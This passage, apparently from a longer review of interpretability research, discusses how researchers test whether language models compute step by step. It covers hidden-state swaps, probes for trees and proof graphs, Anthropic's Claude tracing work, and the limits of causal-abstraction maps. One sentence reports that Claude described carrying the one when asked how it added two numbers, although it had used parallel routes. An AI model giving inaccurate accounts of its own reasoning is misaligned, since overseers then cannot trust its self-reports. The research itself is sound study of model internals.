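Swaps at the fifth thought had almost no effect, although the intermediate result was readable there and the fifth thought alone supported 47% accuracy. The swaps probably failed because the earlier thoughts still held the original result. Researchers therefore have to change every copy of a result before they can use a failed swap to rule out an account.

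The paired lists end in the same number, so the predicted answer is also the other list's own answer, and a swap that copied a finished answer would pass the test too. Using 2, 7, 6 as the other list would avoid this, because its own answer is 41 but the predicted answer after the swap is still 26. Another experiment makes it unlikely that swapping the thoughts just copies a finished answer. When Liang and Pan changed only the last number in a list, restoring the original hidden states at the six thoughts never recovered the original answer, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer always did.

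The model therefore carries the last number separately from the intermediate result and combines the two at the end. Even on a task where each step depends on the one before, it carries some of the information in parallel.

With three steps, the thoughts usually contained both intermediate results, but with four or more they contained only the last one or two. On lists of up to 32 numbers, the model was right 44% of the time, and accuracy fell to 9% when the remainder came from division by 41 instead of 50.

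Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information each step loses. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 can leave only five remainders, so most details of the earlier steps no longer matter. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose some information. When the divisor is 41, which is prime, no multiplier from 1 to 40 loses any, so the model would have to keep track of the whole history. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where each step looked up the next state in one of eight fixed tables.

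Training also affected whether the steps appeared. In the long task, the late intermediate results disappeared from the thoughts when Liang and Pan removed both the training on written steps and the term that ties the two modes together. Among ordinary transformers trained without chain of thought, a three-layer model showed a clear sequence of intermediate results on a five-step task, while a five-layer model showed almost none. Evidence of ordered steps in one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both learned the same task.

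Every list in these experiments requires the same kind of step for each number, so the experiments can show that an intermediate answer exists and that the model uses it, but not that the model skips a question when an earlier answer makes it irrelevant. The lookup task could be adapted to test this. The state would start as "undecided", a low income would change it to "rejected", and no debt figure could change it back. Researchers could then try the two swaps on Ana's run in a network trained from scratch.

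### Sequential and parallel routes in Claude

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports both kinds of computation in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers read and changed features, which are patterns in the model's hidden states that people can often interpret. They built a simpler replacement for parts of the model to trace how features affect one another.

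When Claude had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". After the researchers suppressed these features and activated ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange test, and the result suggests that the model found the state first and then used it to find the capital. But the researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Both routes contributed to the answer, whereas a decision tree sends each input along a single path.

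Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel routes, one to estimate the size of the total and the other to find its last digit, and combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the sequential method of carrying the one.

These examples are not a representative sample. Anthropic reports that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly. Neither example involves a question that an earlier answer makes irrelevant.

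### Trees and graphs that come from the task

A model can represent a tree without using one to make decisions. If a bank gives a clerk a flowchart and asks her how to get from one box to another, she has to understand the flowchart to answer, but her answer doesn't show whether she would follow it when deciding on a loan.

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, studied a task of this kind. The prompt contained a drawing of a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes, and the model had to write the shortest path between two nodes, or through three nodes in turn. The main dataset had 1,000 problems on trees of depth 1 or 2. The researchers tested three reasoning models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and three chat models of similar sizes. The largest reasoning model gave exactly the right path 88.5% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the best chat model.

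The researchers took the hidden states for the nodes in each written path and reduced them to the ten directions in which they varied most. One linear probe then predicted how far apart two nodes were in the tree, and another predicted each node's depth. The probes did better than a control with shuffled nodes. In the largest reasoning model, the probes were also more accurate when the model had solved the problem. However, even at that model's best layer, the correlation between predicted and true depth was only 0.37, so predicted depth accounted for about 13% of the variation in true depth.

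Dawes and colleagues also removed the six dimensions that the two probes used and had the model answer again. Accuracy fell by roughly as much as when they removed the six directions in which hidden states varied most across the chain of thought. Removing the six directions in which the node states varied most lowered accuracy slightly more.

The probes' dimensions lie within the ten main directions for node states, so removing them probably also removes much that has nothing to do with the tree. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that such effects may come from correlated information. A stronger test would be to copy a node's depth from one problem into another and check for a specific wrong path.

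The results were weaker outside the drawn trees. On school mathematics problems that the largest reasoning model had originally solved, removing the distance probe's dimensions lowered its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while removing random dimensions lowered it by 2.7 points. On questions about the common ancestor of two nodes, removing the probes' dimensions left overall accuracy at 40.2%, because newly correct answers made up for the ones the model lost.

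In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a different structure, the directed acyclic graph (DAG), which is a diagram of arrows that never form a loop. Their main dataset, ProofWriter, contains facts such as "Fiona is kind" and rules such as "if someone is green and red then they are nice". In the graph of a proof, arrows run from facts and intermediate conclusions to what follows from them.

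To read the proof graph from the hidden states, the researchers gave the model the facts and rules followed by one statement from the proof, and recorded the hidden states for that statement. Linear probes predicted the statement's depth in the proof, its distance from other statements, and which statements the graph connected directly with an arrow. In Qwen3-14B, an open model, the probes worked best around layer 25. They worked much worse when the input left out the facts and rules, when word counts replaced the hidden states, or when the labels were shuffled.

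Zhong and colleagues then stopped a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, after 384 tokens of reasoning and slightly changed its hidden states in the direction that made the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. They tried this three times on each of 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong.

| Points at which they changed the hidden states | Correct answers out of 363 |
|---|---|
| None | 47 |
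| After 384 tokens | 63 |
| After 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 |
| After 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 |

On problems the model had originally solved, the total stayed between 331 and 336, compared with 332 without the changes. The directions the probes found therefore seem to affect reasoning. But Zhong and colleagues report no comparison with random changes of the same size. They also calculated the changes from the correct proof, so the changes may have worked as a hint about which statements mattered.

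Even a perfect reading of this graph would not identify a decision tree, because a DAG shows only which statements a conclusion depends on and not which question to ask next. For the loan rule, the income-first tree, the debt-first tree and the parallel network all have the same graph, with one arrow from "income is high" to "approve" and another from "debt is low" to "approve".

### When a decision becomes readable

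Another way to look for order is to read a decision at several points during a chain of thought. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. They trained linear probes to predict this decision from Qwen3-8B's hidden states.

Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes scored an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the hidden states added little. The probes' score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. For a version of the model trained to answer without reasoning, the probes scored 0.997 before it gave its answer.

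Mendi and Bent also used probes to identify which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. The probes were right 50.6% of the time before the reasoning and 33.5% at the end of it, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The model thus seems to encode the kind of help first and decide later, as it would if it followed a tree with the kind of help at the root.

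The order in which two answers become readable doesn't show that one leads to the other. The kind of help is a property of the conversation, so the model may represent it simply because it has understood the text. By the end of the reasoning, the model may also have written its decision in words, which the probe could then detect. The test used only 196 examples and four positions in the reasoning. When the test used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, the decision was somewhat more readable before the reasoning began.

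Mendi and Bent changed the written reasoning but did not intervene on hidden states. Cutting the reasoning short altered many decisions. Replacing the missing part with filler of the same length altered even more, which suggests that much of the effect came from disrupting the format. After allowing for this, they found that the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect.

To test for a tree, researchers could copy the hidden state for "a fact needs correcting" into a conversation where someone needs a definition. If the model follows a tree that splits first on the kind of help needed, it should then go on to the questions that matter for corrections, such as whether anyone has already pointed out the mistake.

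### Several accounts can pass the same test

An interchange test requires researchers to decide which part of a hidden state represents a step. The income answer seldom corresponds to a single number in that state, so they often train a map that translates hidden states into the variables of the account and back. If the map is flexible enough, almost any account can pass the test.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the maps between them are unrestricted. They also obtained a perfect interchange score from language models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

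The loan example shows how a map can do this. Suppose a network has memorised a pattern and the right verdict for each of the four kinds of applicant, and never handles income separately from debt. The researchers' map is a table that translates each pattern into an income and a debt. To copy Ben's income into Ana's run, they use the table to translate Ana's pattern into "low income, low debt", change the income to "high", and insert the pattern for "high income, low debt", which is Cara's. The network approves, as the income-first tree predicts. A similar table would make the network pass as a debt-first tree, although it follows neither tree.

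In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) report the same kind of ambiguity in networks trained on logical functions. The networks were small enough for them to list all the candidate explanations. Several algorithms could match one network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. Several subsets of a network's components could also reproduce its behaviour.

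The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. The income answer must then lie along fixed directions in the hidden state, whatever the applicant's debt. Copying Ben's income into Ana's run changes her hidden state only along those directions, and in the network that memorised four patterns, the result may not resemble any of the four. That network is no longer guaranteed to give the predicted verdict, so passing the test is stronger evidence.

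Sutter and colleagues reply that this remedy relies on an assumption about how models store information. That assumption can fail, since Nadaf found tasks where a small neural network could recover an answer that the logit lens could not. A model might therefore follow a tree but fail a linear test.

Liang and Pan did their swaps by copying the whole hidden state at one position, without trained maps. This makes a misleading match less likely, but it is also less precise. The hidden state at the end of a loan application may contain both the income answer and the debt figure, so copying all of it would not show which one changed the verdict.

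As with probes, researchers can also fit a map on some applicants, test it on others, and compare its score with the score for an untrained copy of the model. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that questions about what a network represents are best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not always need a unique explanation, and that an account could be good enough if it predicts what a model will do and how to change it. A bank that wants to know the effect of editing the income answer could use any account that predicts it correctly. But if the bank wants to know whether the model considers income before debt, it needs swaps for which the competing accounts predict different verdicts.
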